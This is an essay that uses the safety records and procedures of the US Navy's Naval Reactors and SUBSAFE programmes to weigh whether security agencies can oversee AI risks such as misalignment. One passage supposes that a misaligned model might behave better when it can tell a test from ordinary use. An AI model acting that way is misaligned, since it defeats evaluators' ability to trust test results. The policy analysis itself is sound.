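# Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE: what two US Navy safety programmes show about security agencies overseeing AI

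## The two Navy programmes and the dispute over who should oversee AI

Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE are two United States Navy safety programmes. Naval Reactors is responsible for the nuclear reactors that power American submarines and aircraft carriers. SUBSAFE is responsible for keeping seawater out of submarines and ensuring that a flooding submarine can return to the surface. Both belong to the defence establishment, write and enforce most of their own rules, and have very good accident records. Their history is relevant to the newer question of whether national-security agencies are fit to oversee artificial intelligence, or whether people trained to look for enemies would overlook dangers that no enemy intends.

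Naval Reactors works to prevent reactor accidents and to protect crews, shipyard workers and the public from radiation. It began in August 1948, when the Navy set up a Nuclear Power Branch inside its ship-design bureau under Hyman Rickover, then a captain. The National Nuclear Security Administration's (NNSA) *Powering the Navy* describes Naval Reactors today as a joint body of the Navy and the Department of Energy. Its director is also a deputy administrator of the NNSA, which is part of the Energy Department. The office is responsible for propulsion plants from their first design to the disposal of their spent fuel. It also regulates itself. According to the Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, a budget document, the office's mission includes setting and enforcing the standards for reactor safety and radiation control. In civilian nuclear power, an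 outside licensing body does this work.

SUBSAFE, the Submarine Safety Program, is narrower. The Navy created it in June 1963, less than two months after the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank with all 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told a congressional committee that its purpose is "maximum reasonable assurance of watertight integrity and recovery capability". Other programmes cover fire, weapons and the reactor. SUBSAFE is part of Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), the Navy's engineering organisation for ships, rather than a separate agency. One NAVSEA office manages the programme and audits the work, while another has final authority over technical requirements.

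### Some terms from the submarine

A naval reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms in its core. This heats water in a closed loop, which is under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. In the steam generators, this water heats a second closed loop across a watertight barrier. The second loop is at lower pressure, so its water boils. The steam turns the turbines that drive the propeller and supply electricity, then condenses and returns to the steam generators. None of these steps needs air, so food is the main limit on how long a submarine can stay submerged (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025; Naval Reactors publishes under this formal name). The radioactive products of fission are supposed to stay inside the fuel. A reactor accident usually means damage to the core that threatens to release them, most often because cooling has failed.

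Test depth is the greatest depth at which a submarine may operate in normal service, and crews take the boat down to it on trials. Crush depth is the greater depth at which sea pressure collapses the hull. A boat that takes on water near test depth has little margin and two ways to surface. It can drive upwards under its own power, which needs the reactor, or it can blow its ballast. A submarine dives by letting seawater into its main ballast tanks, and to blow them the crew releases compressed air that forces the water out, making the boat light enough to rise. This is harder at depth because sea pressure grows by roughly one atmosphere for every ten metres. At 300 metres the pressure is about 31 atmospheres, so air that would fill 31 cubic metres at the surface fills only one. On Thresher, by the Navy's best reconstruction, propulsion and the ballast blow both failed. Shutting down the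 reactor is the cautious choice in a power station, but in a deep submarine it can remove one of the two ways to surface.

Certification is the Navy's formal finding that a submarine meets the SUBSAFE requirements. It covers design, material, fabrication and testing within the SUBSAFE boundary, which contains the structures, systems and components on which watertightness and recovery depend. Certification rests on objective quality evidence, meaning the signed records of the work and the tests. Sullivan told the committee that without those records there is no basis for certification, no matter how good the work was.

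A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. Accident counts are hard to interpret without knowing the total operating time. Naval Reactors had 97 reactors at the end of 2024 and reported a total of more than 7,600 reactor-years. By August 2025 the total had passed 7,700, according to *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief*, an item from DVIDS, the US military's media service. At a rate of one serious accident per thousand reactor-years, that much operation would on average have produced seven or eight serious accidents.

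### The argument against security agencies

The dispute arose after Britain and the United States renamed the public bodies that test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Britain had founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. On 3 June, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new American name does not mention security, but the remit leans towards it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quoted instructions to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and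 to look into foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

A body that tests AI can have a security remit without being part of a security agency. The American centre stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian body (NIST, 2025), and the British AI Security Institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, is a clearer example of a security agency's involvement. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the NSA was taking a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing models.

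Critics of these moves have objected to different things, and few of them set out a full argument. Reconstructed from its parts, it would run as follows:

1. An organisation attends to the dangers that its mission and training teach it to see.
2. The mission of a security agency teaches it to see danger in the form of an adversary, such as a hostile state, a terrorist or a criminal.
3. Misalignment, which is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend, has no adversary behind it. Neither do many domestic harms, such as discrimination by a hiring system.
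4. If the agency in the lead ignores a danger, no other body will have the access or the money to make up for it.

It would follow that under the lead of security agencies misalignment and many domestic harms would go unattended.

Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was "deeply concerned" at the renaming, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports his worry that a narrower remit might leave harms to people and society unaddressed. The UK government's press release for the renaming, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gave him grounds for this. In it, ministers promised work on weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, but ruled out a focus on bias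 or freedom of speech. The remit roughly separates harms that have a culprit from harms that don't, rather than foreign harms from domestic ones, since fraud and child abuse hurt the domestic public. A swindler intends the victim's loss, but a hiring model can turn away more women than men without anyone intending it. This division is fairly good evidence that a security remit makes people look for an adversary.

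Other critics had different complaints. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to the British institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and warned that frontier models bring risks into defence work, including cyber vulnerabilities. This complaint is more about the military use of AI than about what a security body would overlook. Carvao (2025) interpreted the renaming of the American institute as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. If Carvao is right, the neglect would come from commercial ambition, and keeping the security agencies out would not fix it.

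The misalignment half of the argument is harder to attribute to anyone, and the British record is evidence against it. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament ten days after the renaming, Kyle (2025) said that risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and called the institute critical to dealing with them. Statements of intent are easy to make, and this one doesn't show how an agency would divide its staff between misalignment and bioweapons, but it does combine a security remit with a concern about misalignment. ITIF (2025), a technology-policy think tank, thought the renaming achieved little either way, because the institute had always worked mainly on extreme risks.

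Kyle also responded to the fear that nobody else would take over the work the institute had dropped. He wrote that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through a Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. The strength of this answer depends on whether those programmes can access the models as the institute can.

### What two successes can refute

Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE bear on the claim that an agency with a security mission will neglect accidents. The Navy's mission is highly adversarial, and Naval Reactors' current director told a Senate subcommittee that "we must outpace adversaries" (Houston, 2026, *Statement of Admiral William Houston*). Yet for more than sixty years, these two parts of the Navy have mainly dealt with hazards that involve no adversary, such as bad welds and overheating reactor cores. A security mission therefore does not by itself make an organisation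 neglect accidents.

The use of these programmes in the AI debate is also a reconstruction. Writers on AI governance draw heavily on nuclear history, but often on other parts of it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that make the comparison and sorted them into four areas: the early governance of a new technology, international strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The works on early governance and strategy deal with the atomic bomb, the failed plans for its international control, arms races and deterrence. A common objection to these comparisons is that AI is a general-purpose technology, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms. Hatz replies that a precedent can be useful even where the technologies differ, for example by showing which policies would not carry over. The Navy programmes need even less similarity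 to AI to serve as a counterexample, because the claim they are used against is about what security agencies are able to notice. The similarity matters only if someone goes on to recommend the Navy's methods for AI.

One clear exception is enough to disprove the critic's claim if it is that security bodies cannot do accident safety, but two exceptions are only weak evidence against the claim that they usually do not. Suppose, with invented figures, that nine out of ten security programmes neglect accidents. Among twenty security programmes, we would expect two good ones, and there would be about a 61 per cent chance of finding two or more. An admirer who looked for success stories would find them and learn nothing about the other eighteen programmes. The two Navy programmes are also not independent, because they share a parent service and a fleet of submarines, and some of the habits that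 made one careful may well have made the other careful too.

Even so, some people in safety engineering count defence as a whole among the surprisingly safe industries, alongside commercial aviation. They cite SUBSAFE and the fact that no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. These cases were picked for their good outcomes, so they cannot show that defence as a whole is safe. Supporting that conclusion would require examining the military programmes that did badly as well.

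The critic can also revise the argument. Perhaps security agencies attend to accidents only when the accidents threaten their own forces. The Navy fits this version well. As the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program points out, the crew lives close to the reactor and depends on it for air, water and propulsion. The fleet also loses a submarine whether an enemy or an accident sinks it. Even Naval Reactors' care for the environment, which protects the domestic public from one kind of pollution, has a military use. The programme recognised from the start that environmental safety would be key to the acceptance of its ships, which more than 150 foreign ports now welcome. If the revised argument also holds for AI, a security agency would take misalignment seriously to the extent that it expected to rely on the models or to suffer from them, but it would still have little reason to care about a biased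 hiring system. On that reading, the Navy's record is relevant to the misalignment half of the dispute but not to most of the domestic half.

### Two meanings of "non-adversarial"

The word "non-adversarial" can mislead here because it may describe a hazard or an audit. A hazard is non-adversarial when no enemy is behind it, as with seawater under pressure. An audit is non-adversarial, or cooperative, when inspectors and the people they inspect treat finding faults as a shared task. When an inspector fines a factory over a leaking tank, the audit is adversarial even though the hazard is not. The reverse is true when a bank hires friendly hackers to test its defences against real attackers.

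The argument about neglect concerns hazards, so the counterexample holds whether or not Navy inspectors get on with the shipyards. Whether a security agency would treat AI companies as partners or as suspects is a separate worry that needs its own evidence. Sullivan's general account of the SUBSAFE audits does not settle it, because audits of the kind he described could be friendly or hostile. He said they hold personnel at all levels accountable, and they extend to contractors, the fleet and NAVSEA's own headquarters.

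The first meaning also fits AI less neatly than it fits a submarine. Seawater affects a submarine the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting it, but a misaligned model might behave better during a test if it could tell the test from ordinary use. Such a model would be an unintended hazard that acted in some respects like an opponent, and a security agency's suspicious habits could be of some use against it.

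## What the accident counts show

The two programmes are evidence against the critics only if the Navy has had few accidents and neither luck nor better ships explain why. Sullivan gave Congress the figures that SUBSAFE's admirers usually quote. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat, an average of one every three years. After the programme began in June 1963, the Navy lost one more, USS Scorpion, which sank in the Atlantic in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified, and the Navy has never lost a certified submarine at sea.

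### Which losses make up the sixteen

Thresher is the last of the sixteen lost boats that Lloyd (2006) names in *SUBSAFE*, a set of slides for NASA managers. Some accounts mistakenly leave it out of the sixteen. *Every day, we work to make sure that it does not happen* (2013), published in The Day for the fiftieth anniversary of the sinking, places all sixteen losses before Thresher.

Lloyd's list includes R-19, even though it belonged to the Royal Navy by 1942. It omits four American submarines that ran aground during the Second World War, but includes H-1, which ran aground in 1920. *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents* (Cox, 2018), a case-by-case review for the Navy's historical office, notes that the total depends on how one counts. R-19 and S-26, for instance, both sank after friendly warships mistook them for German U-boats and rammed them. Removing those two as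 a kind of combat loss and adding the four groundings gives eighteen. The submarine veterans' list, Perch Base's *Lost Submarine Listings*, has twelve peacetime losses, eleven before SUBSAFE and then Scorpion. Eighteen losses in 48 years is one every two years and eight months, and eleven in about 43 years of peace is about one every four years. The Navy's round figure lies between these two rates.

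Scorpion is harder to classify. Sullivan told Congress that the evidence pointed to causes SUBSAFE would not have mitigated, and Lloyd said more firmly that the programme would not have prevented the loss. Yet Naval Sea Systems Command, which runs SUBSAFE, gives the cause as unknown. After searchers found the wreck, the court of inquiry met again and studied thousands of photographs, but still could not determine what had happened. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, nine dives to the wreck by the submersible Trieste II in 1969 did not settle it either. Cox reports that the court had put a torpedo accident first among the possible causes, and that the likelihood of a Soviet attack is about zero. Without a known cause, nobody can be sure that certification would have made no difference. It is safer to count the loss against the Navy, which was still sending an uncertified boat to sea nearly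 five years after the programme began.

### The odds of a single loss since 1963

A Poisson calculation gives the probability of a certain number of accidents when they happen independently and at a steady average rate. If the expected number is m, the probability of none is e^(−m) and the probability of exactly one is m × e^(−m), so the probability of at most one is (1 + m) × e^(−m). At one loss every three years, m is about 21 for the 63.5 years from June 1963 to December 2026, and the probability of at most one loss is about 1 in 70 million.

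That number overstates the evidence against luck, because it treats the old rate as exactly known. A fairer method compares the two periods directly. If the risk per year had stayed the same from 1915 to 2026, each of the seventeen losses would have had a 43 per cent chance of falling in the first 48 years (48 divided by 111.5). The chance of at least sixteen falling in those years would be about 1 in 70,000, so luck is still a very poor explanation.

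The answer depends a good deal on which losses are counted. The last two columns of the table show the chance of so few losses since June 1963 if the risk had stayed the same. The first of these is calculated by taking the old rate as exact, and the second by comparing the two periods.

| Losses counted | Before SUBSAFE | Expected since | Actual since | Chance, old rate exact | Chance, periods compared |
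|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All non-combat losses | 16 in 48 years | 21 | 1 | 1 in 70 million | 1 in 70,000 |
| Losses after 1945 only | 3 in 18 years | 11 | 1 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Clear flooding losses | 4 in 48 years | 5 | 0 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 30 |
| Flooding and unexplained losses | 7 in 48 years | 9 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 70 |
| Collision, grounding and fire | 9 in 48 years | 12 | 0 | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

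The post-1945 baseline matters because submarines were already getting safer before Thresher sank. The Naval History and Heritage Command lists four commissioned submarines that have sunk by accident since the Second World War: Cochino, Stickleback, Thresher and Scorpion. Three of these sank before SUBSAFE, a rate of one every six years. Even this comparison is biased in the programme's favour, because the Navy created SUBSAFE in response to a disaster, so the "before" period was bound to end with one. Leaving out Thresher gives two losses before SUBSAFE and one after. If the risk had not changed, a split at least that favourable to SUBSAFE would still occur about one time in eight.

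A stricter test counts only losses from flooding, the kind SUBSAFE might have prevented. Four of the sixteen losses in Cox's accounts look like clear cases. Leaking battery acid led to a hull breach on F-4 in 1915. S-5 in 1920 and Squalus in 1939 took in water through the main air induction, the large inlet that supplied the diesel engines. The fourth is Thresher, though some acoustic experts doubt the official account because the recordings lack the noise that a leak at that depth should have made. Three others (O-9, R-12 and S-28) sank during a test dive or exercises, and the cause is unknown. The flooding record has improved whether or not these three are included, but with so few cases the evidence is modest.

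The last row of the table weakens the case for crediting SUBSAFE with the fall in losses. Collisions, a grounding and a fire sank nine of the sixteen boats, and the programme does not try to prevent such accidents. If Scorpion is counted as unexplained, they have sunk no commissioned American submarine since 1963. At the old rate, they would have sunk about twelve. Losses outside the programme's scope fell at least as steeply as losses within it, so something else was also making submarines safer during that time.

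### Better boats, fleet size and time at sea

Nuclear propulsion probably accounts for much of the fall in sinkings that SUBSAFE does not explain. A diesel submarine had to come to the surface, or close to it, to draw in air and recharge its batteries, as the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program explains. This exposed it to passing ships, which sank O-5, S-51 and S-4 in the 1920s. Diesel boats also needed the air inlets through which S-5 and Squalus flooded, and large batteries of the kind that exploded on Cochino. Nuclear boats need no air for propulsion, so several of these causes of sinking would have become rarer even without SUBSAFE audits.

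Comparing nuclear boats only with other nuclear boats removes most of this effect. The commissioning and decommissioning dates published by the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program give a total of about 80 submarine-years before June 1963, and more than 5,500 between then and the end of 2024. There was one loss in each period. If the risk per submarine-year had been constant, there would be about a 3 per cent chance of either loss falling in so short an early period. This is some evidence of a real improvement, but it has the same flaw as before, because the loss of Thresher determined when the early period ends. It is more persuasive that the Navy has operated nuclear submarines for 58 years since Scorpion without losing another at sea.

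Fleet size explains very little of the fall in losses. Based on the same dates, an average of about 90 nuclear submarines have been in commission since 1963, besides the remaining diesel boats. If a shrinking fleet explained the fall from 21 expected losses to one, the Navy would have needed an average of about 1,900 submarines before 1963, many times more than it ever had.

Operating tempo, the time boats spend at sea, is a more serious candidate because a submarine in a shipyard is not exposed to the risks of a patrol. Mueller, Caskey and Bradford (2026), in *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities*, counted 17 per cent more nuclear-powered ships in operation than in 1966, but about three times as many in overhaul. Peck (2026), in *15,000 operational days lost due to US submarine maintenance delays, GAO finds*, reported that congressional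 auditors found the submarine force had lost 15,000 operating days to maintenance delays in ten years. That is equivalent to keeping about four boats in a force of nearly seventy tied up all the time, which would reduce the expected number of losses by only a few per cent.

The distance travelled also suggests a busy fleet. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2017) reported a total of over 160 million miles on nuclear power, and by December 2024 the total had passed 177 million. That is an average of about 2.3 million miles a year, or nearly 30,000 per ship, including carriers.

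### Zero reactor accidents

Naval Reactors' claim is simpler. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program reports that in more than 7,600 reactor-years it has never had a reactor accident, or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. The distance usually cited with this claim had passed 179 million miles by April 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026). Distance is a poor measure of exposure to reactor accidents, because a core can lose its cooling while the ship is stationary.

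Reactor-years are a better measure, but the programme's total probably overstates the time that naval reactors have spent producing power. In 2017 the programme had 101 reactors and had accumulated over 6,900 reactor-years. Over roughly the next seven years, the total grew by about one reactor-year per reactor per calendar year, which suggests that it includes time in port and in overhaul, when many of the reactors were shut down. A shut-down core still produces heat and can be damaged, so that time is not free of risk.

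A fleet can have no accidents on record and still carry some risk. If the true rate is r accidents per reactor-year, the probability of none in N reactor-years is e^(−rN). The upper bound with 95 per cent confidence is the rate at which that probability is 5 per cent. Setting e^(−rN) equal to 0.05 gives rN = ln 20, which is very nearly 3, so the bound is about 3/N, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For the Navy's 7,600 reactor-years, the bound is roughly 1 accident per 2,500 reactor-years. The Navy's record cannot quite exclude that rate, at which a fleet of 97 reactors would have an accident about every 26 years.

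Commercial power reactors in the United States have run for about 5,000 reactor-years and have had one core meltdown, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. At that rate, the expected number of accidents in the Navy's reactors by now would be 1.5, with a 22 per cent chance of none. The contrast is weaker still once we allow for uncertainty in the civilian rate. If both kinds of reactor were equally safe, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that a single accident happened on the civilian side, because 40 per cent of the combined reactor-years were there.

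The Navy's record of no accidents is therefore statistically indistinguishable from the civilian record. The civilian count could reasonably be two, because some fuel melted in 1966 at Fermi 1, a demonstration breeder reactor in Michigan. The equivalent chance is then 16 per cent, which is still not remarkable. Even if the civilian rate were known to be exactly one accident in 5,000 reactor-years, the Navy would need 15,000 accident-free reactor-years to show that its own rate was lower at the usual 5 per cent level. At the present size of the fleet, it would reach that total in about 2100.

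This is less than the programme's reputation suggests, but it doesn't support the critics of security agencies either. If a military body tended to neglect accidents, its reactors should have a higher accident rate than those under a civilian licensing authority. The naval data show no sign of a higher rate, and they are hard to reconcile with one much more than twice the civilian rate.

The two kinds of reactor also differ too much for the raw rates to show which organisation is more careful. A large commercial reactor produces around 3,000 megawatts of heat, many times as much as a submarine's. After shutdown, decaying fission products keep heating the core, at first at several per cent of full power, so a small reactor has much less heat to remove. Commercial plants also run near full power for a year or more at a time, whereas a warship often needs only a fraction of its power and spends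 long periods in port. These differences favour the Navy, but a naval reactor also has to change power quickly, work in a moving hull and survive the shock of battle, and many of its crew are in their early twenties. Nobody has a good way to adjust the rates for all these differences.

### Losses and accidents at the edge of the count

Some of the worst events since 1963 do not appear in either total. USS Guitarro, a nuclear submarine, flooded and sank at the pier in May 1969 while Mare Island shipyard in California was still building it. SUBSAFE, which was meant to prevent flooding, was then six years old. The yard raised the boat, which entered service in 1972, almost three years late. Leaving Guitarro out is consistent with the older list, which also omits S-48, a submarine that sank on a dive in 1921, before it was commissioned. Guitarro's recovery would not have been enough to exclude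 it, since Squalus also returned to service and is one of the sixteen.

A shipyard worker started a fire aboard USS Miami during an overhaul in Maine in May 2012. The submarine did not sink and nobody died, but the Navy estimated repairs at more than $700 million and decommissioned it in 2014. No enemy was involved, but the loss is not clearly an accident because the worker confessed to arson. Either way, fire is outside SUBSAFE's remit.

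Two collisions with the sea floor, however, suggest that SUBSAFE works. USS San Francisco struck an underwater mountain south of Guam at high speed in January 2005. The impact killed one sailor and injured 25, according to Cox, and badly damaged the bow, but the boat was able to surface and the Navy repaired it with major parts from another submarine. USS Connecticut hit a seamount in the South China Sea in October 2021 and also returned to port. Both collisions were failures of navigation, which SUBSAFE does not regulate. The hulls stayed watertight enough and the boats could still surface, which is what the programme is supposed to ensure. A count of sinkings leaves out both collisions, so it misses a serious accident and some of the better evidence that the safety margin is real.

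The result changes considerably if the count covers every submarine, in commission or under construction, that sank or never returned to service after an accident or fire. From Cox's list, the losses since June 1963 would then be Scorpion, Guitarro, Miami and two diesel boats, Chopper and Bonefish. Chopper lost electrical power in 1969 and plunged so far below its test depth that the Navy retired it, and a fire on Bonefish killed three men in 1988. The same rule still gives three losses between the end of the war and SUBSAFE. Five in 63.5 years is a lower rate than three in 18, but if the risk had been constant, a difference at least this large would arise about a quarter of the time. Survival has clearly improved, since 228 people died on Thresher and Scorpion but only three died on the other four boats in the post-1963 count.

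The count also depends on what "reactor accident" means, which neither the 2017 summary nor the 2025 report defines. Neither counts the loss of Thresher or Scorpion as one, although both ships' reactors lie on the Atlantic floor. Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender (2026) argue in *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* that the fuel should stay intact indefinitely, since its cladding corrodes only a few millionths of an inch a year and seawater helps to cool it. Leaving the two ships out is defensible if a reactor accident requires damage to the core. But the Navy's own reconstruction of the Thresher sinking includes a reactor shutdown that left the boat without propulsion, so a count of zero damaged cores does not mean that reactors have played no part in fatal accidents.

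Most of the people who compile these figures work for the programmes themselves. Three members of Naval Reactors wrote the environmental report, and their director approved the text. In 2017 the programme sent a summary of its annual reports to the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a civilian agency that does not license the Navy's reactors. The Environmental Protection Agency has surveyed American harbours independently and obtained results consistent with the Navy's. Such surveys would help to reveal a large release in port, but not fuel damage that a crew had contained at sea.

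Outsiders can check the submarine losses more easily, because a sinking leaves the names of the dead and usually a wreck, and private projects such as On Eternal Patrol keep their own lists of boats and men. A melted core would also be hard to hide from the crew, the shipyard and the people who had to replace it. For anything smaller, including the minor releases and falsified records that are now known, the public total depends on what Naval Reactors decides to call an accident.

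## How Naval Reactors builds safety into its decisions

Accident counts cannot show whether Naval Reactors prevents accidents or has just been lucky, but its working procedures provide separate evidence. NASA (2003), the second volume of a study comparing NASA's safety methods with the Navy's, found that Naval Reactors treats reactor safety as part of every engineer's job. The office also has a small safety section, which cannot veto anything. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if a security mission distracted people from accidents, since safety would then be a side issue in the office's daily work.

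### Rickover's two posts and the order that preserved them

In 1946 the Navy sent Rickover and seven colleagues to the atomic laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to study whether a reactor could power a ship. From January 1947 the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for developing reactors. Yang writes in *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy* that the commission doubted a nuclear submarine was feasible and refused to accept the Navy as an equal partner. It gave way after the Navy threatened to make its own contracts with industry. In February 1949 Rickover became head of the commission's Naval Reactors Branch while keeping his Navy post, according to *History of Naval Reactors*, published by the private Naval Reactors Historical Association.

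In Yang's account, having two superiors, the commission and the Navy, left Rickover with less supervision. If the commission refused something, he could answer that it was a priority for the Navy, and if the Navy refused, he could appeal to the commission. One small group of engineers was now involved in both the reactor research and the ships, and few people elsewhere had the knowledge and authority to contradict them.

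Rickover retired on 31 January 1982, after almost 34 years in charge. The next day President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344, which turned the arrangement into a rule. The order (Reagan Library, 1982) puts a single director over both halves of the programme, one in the Navy and one in the Department of Energy, which had inherited the commission's reactor work. The director must have technical experience in naval nuclear propulsion and serves for eight years, unless the secretaries of both departments agree to shorten or extend the term. A naval officer in the post holds the rank of four-star admiral. The order also allows a civilian director, though every director so far has been an admiral.

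The order also gives the office legal responsibility from design to disposal and the power to regulate itself. It requires the director to set and enforce safety standards that cover workers, operators, the public and the environment, so a military office has a formal duty to protect the public. A critic of security agencies could argue that naval engineers attend to accidents because they have been ordered to, and that an agency without such a duty might not. That argument has some force, although Reagan's stated aim was to preserve practices that already existed.

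A president can normally revoke an earlier president's executive order. Congress prevented this in 1984 by writing this one into law, and confirmed it in 1999 when it placed the Energy Department's half of the programme under the NNSA. The latest change mostly affects where the provision sits in the law. Counsel Stack's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* shows that an act of 18 December 2025 repealed the provision that kept the order in force and restated it among the laws on the armed forces. The order still stands "until changed by law". The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* identifies the act as the annual defence authorisation for fiscal 2026.

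The director's long term is meant to keep him in office long enough to live with the consequences of his decisions. NASA called it the longest chartered tenure in the military. In practice, the six directors between Rickover and the present one served an average of seven years. John Richardson left after three, in 2015, to become Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer.

In 2026 the Navy began moving roughly 70 per cent of NAVSEA's functions and staff into new acquisition organisations. Naval Reactors is formally part of NAVSEA, so its place on the organisation chart may change, but *History of Naval Reactors* notes that the effect on the office is not yet public. Seapower's *Small Relieves Downey as Commander Naval Sea Systems Command* (2026) reported one step in the reorganisation. On 6 August, two admirals took over jobs that one had held, as commander of NAVSEA and as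 head of the new portfolio for industrial operations. The Naval Reactors director's powers come from the order, and the Navy cannot remove them by reorganising.

### What NASA's visitors could observe

NASA and the Navy set up their exchange in August 2002. NASA's team first studied SUBSAFE, then met Naval Reactors staff five times between October 2002 and June 2003, with a pause after the space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February. The five meetings lasted about 25 hours in total, according to the published timetable. The first two were for an overview and planning, and the third was a training seminar. Only the last two covered the procedures in detail. They took about twelve hours together and were partly classified. NASA lists no visit to a laboratory, shipyard or ship among the five.

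Naval Reactors also checked the text, and Storm Kauffman, who ran its reactor safety and analysis, signed a page vouching for the accuracy of the description and of the comparison with the shuttle. The recommendations were NASA's alone. A visit of this kind is good evidence of what the rules are, how many people work where, and how managers want their engineers to behave. Thousands of people had worked under these procedures and would have recognised an invented one. But a visit is poor evidence of how often engineers dissent, how often the director sides with them, or what happens to their careers afterwards, and NASA gives no figures for any of these. The visitors had just lost seven astronauts and were looking for methods to adopt, which gave them a reason to notice strengths before faults.

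### One decision from start to finish

The Bettis laboratory, near Pittsburgh, is one of two that design the Navy's reactors. Suppose its engineers want to change the alloy in a coolant valve. NASA's account is detailed enough to follow this hypothetical request through each stage.

The engineers put their recommendation in a letter without first asking headquarters in Washington whether it would agree, so the laboratory remains responsible for its own technical judgement. The laboratory's experts in all the related disciplines review the letter. If any of them disagrees, the letter must describe the objection and explain why it was not acted on. If the objection concerns reactor safety, the laboratory's general manager must also hear it. Copies of the letter go to the other laboratory and to headquarters.

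All official business takes place by letter. Nobody may take action by email, and a telephone call counts only if someone documents it in writing. Urgent equipment faults have a quicker route, but it still leaves a written record and requires all the reviews.

At headquarters, the recommendation goes to the engineer responsible for that type of valve. This engineer makes the first decision, despite being on the lowest of four levels, below a group head, a section head and the director. The engineer asks other sections for comments, consults more experienced colleagues, often goes back to the laboratory with questions, and then decides whether to approve, approve with comments or refuse. The reply must be the engineer's best attempt at a finished letter, not a rough draft for a superior to improve.

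The reply then circulates inside headquarters in copies known as tissues. Its author lists the people who must concur and, separately, those who only receive a copy. Anyone on the second list can ask for names to be added to the first, for example if the author has forgotten the materials specialists. A pink copy goes to the director at the same time. In Rickover's day these were carbon copies, and Yang describes him taking the pinks home every night and expecting his officers to know more about their own sections than he did. A director who has doubts can put the letter on hold, which stops it from being sent until staff, usually the author and the section head, have cleared it with him.

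Each reviewer must judge whether the action is sound in the reviewer's own discipline and whether it is suitable overall. If reviewers judged only their own discipline, a welding expert could approve the welds in a plan he thought was a mistake. The reviewer and the author first try to resolve any objection themselves, and if they can't, their section heads try. If the disagreement remains, the objectors write a dissent, and the director discusses both positions before he orders more analysis or decides.

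If the new valve would substantially change how sailors operate the plant, a section that includes fleet operators on shore duty must also concur, and a crew may try out the procedure under controlled conditions. If the letter changes in substance while it circulates, the author must go back to the people who have already concurred or send round a new set of tissues. Even after the final reply arrives, the laboratory is expected to object if it sees a technical fault.

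This procedure's main strength is that it does not treat silence as consent. Disputes that the engineers cannot settle also go to the director by a fixed route, so a doubter can get a hearing without going outside the normal process. But the doubter must first hold out against colleagues and section heads. Outsiders cannot tell how many objections are dropped at that stage, because unanimous letters look the same whether the engineers were persuaded or worn down. Frank Bowman, the director at the time of the visit, seems to have been aware of this problem, as he said he was uncomfortable if he heard no differing opinions on an important decision.

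### The staff and contracts behind the letters

All this paperwork is useful only if its readers understand it. In 2003 headquarters had about 380 staff, of whom 300 were engineers, and another 240 people worked in its field offices at laboratories, shipyards and contractors. Every manager, including the director of public communications, had technical training in nuclear engineering or a related field. Twenty-five people at headquarters reported directly to the admiral, with generally no more than two technical levels below them. Counting the field offices and main contractors, he had about 40 direct reports. That is far more than most managers would attempt, and it means bad news goes through few people before it reaches him.

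The sections at headquarters overlap on purpose. A problem with a pump would concern the component section, the fluid systems section, the project officer for the ship and perhaps the materials and safety sections. In an example Yang gives from Rickover's time, corrosion was fouling reactor valves. Rickover held the officer in charge of valves and pipes responsible, along with the safety engineer, the submarine's project officer and the project officer for the work site.

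Private reports give the director a source of information independent of his section heads. The heads of the field offices and the main contractors speak to him privately at least once a fortnight and also write to him every fortnight. Managers one level down at the contractors write every four weeks. The captain of a nuclear-powered ship writes every quarter, or every month while the ship is in maintenance, so a fleet of eighty ships would send at least 320 letters a year. Anyone who writes from a contractor or field office must also discuss the letter's subject with the responsible people at headquarters. This requirement probably makes the letters more accurate, but it gives little protection to a writer who is afraid of those people.

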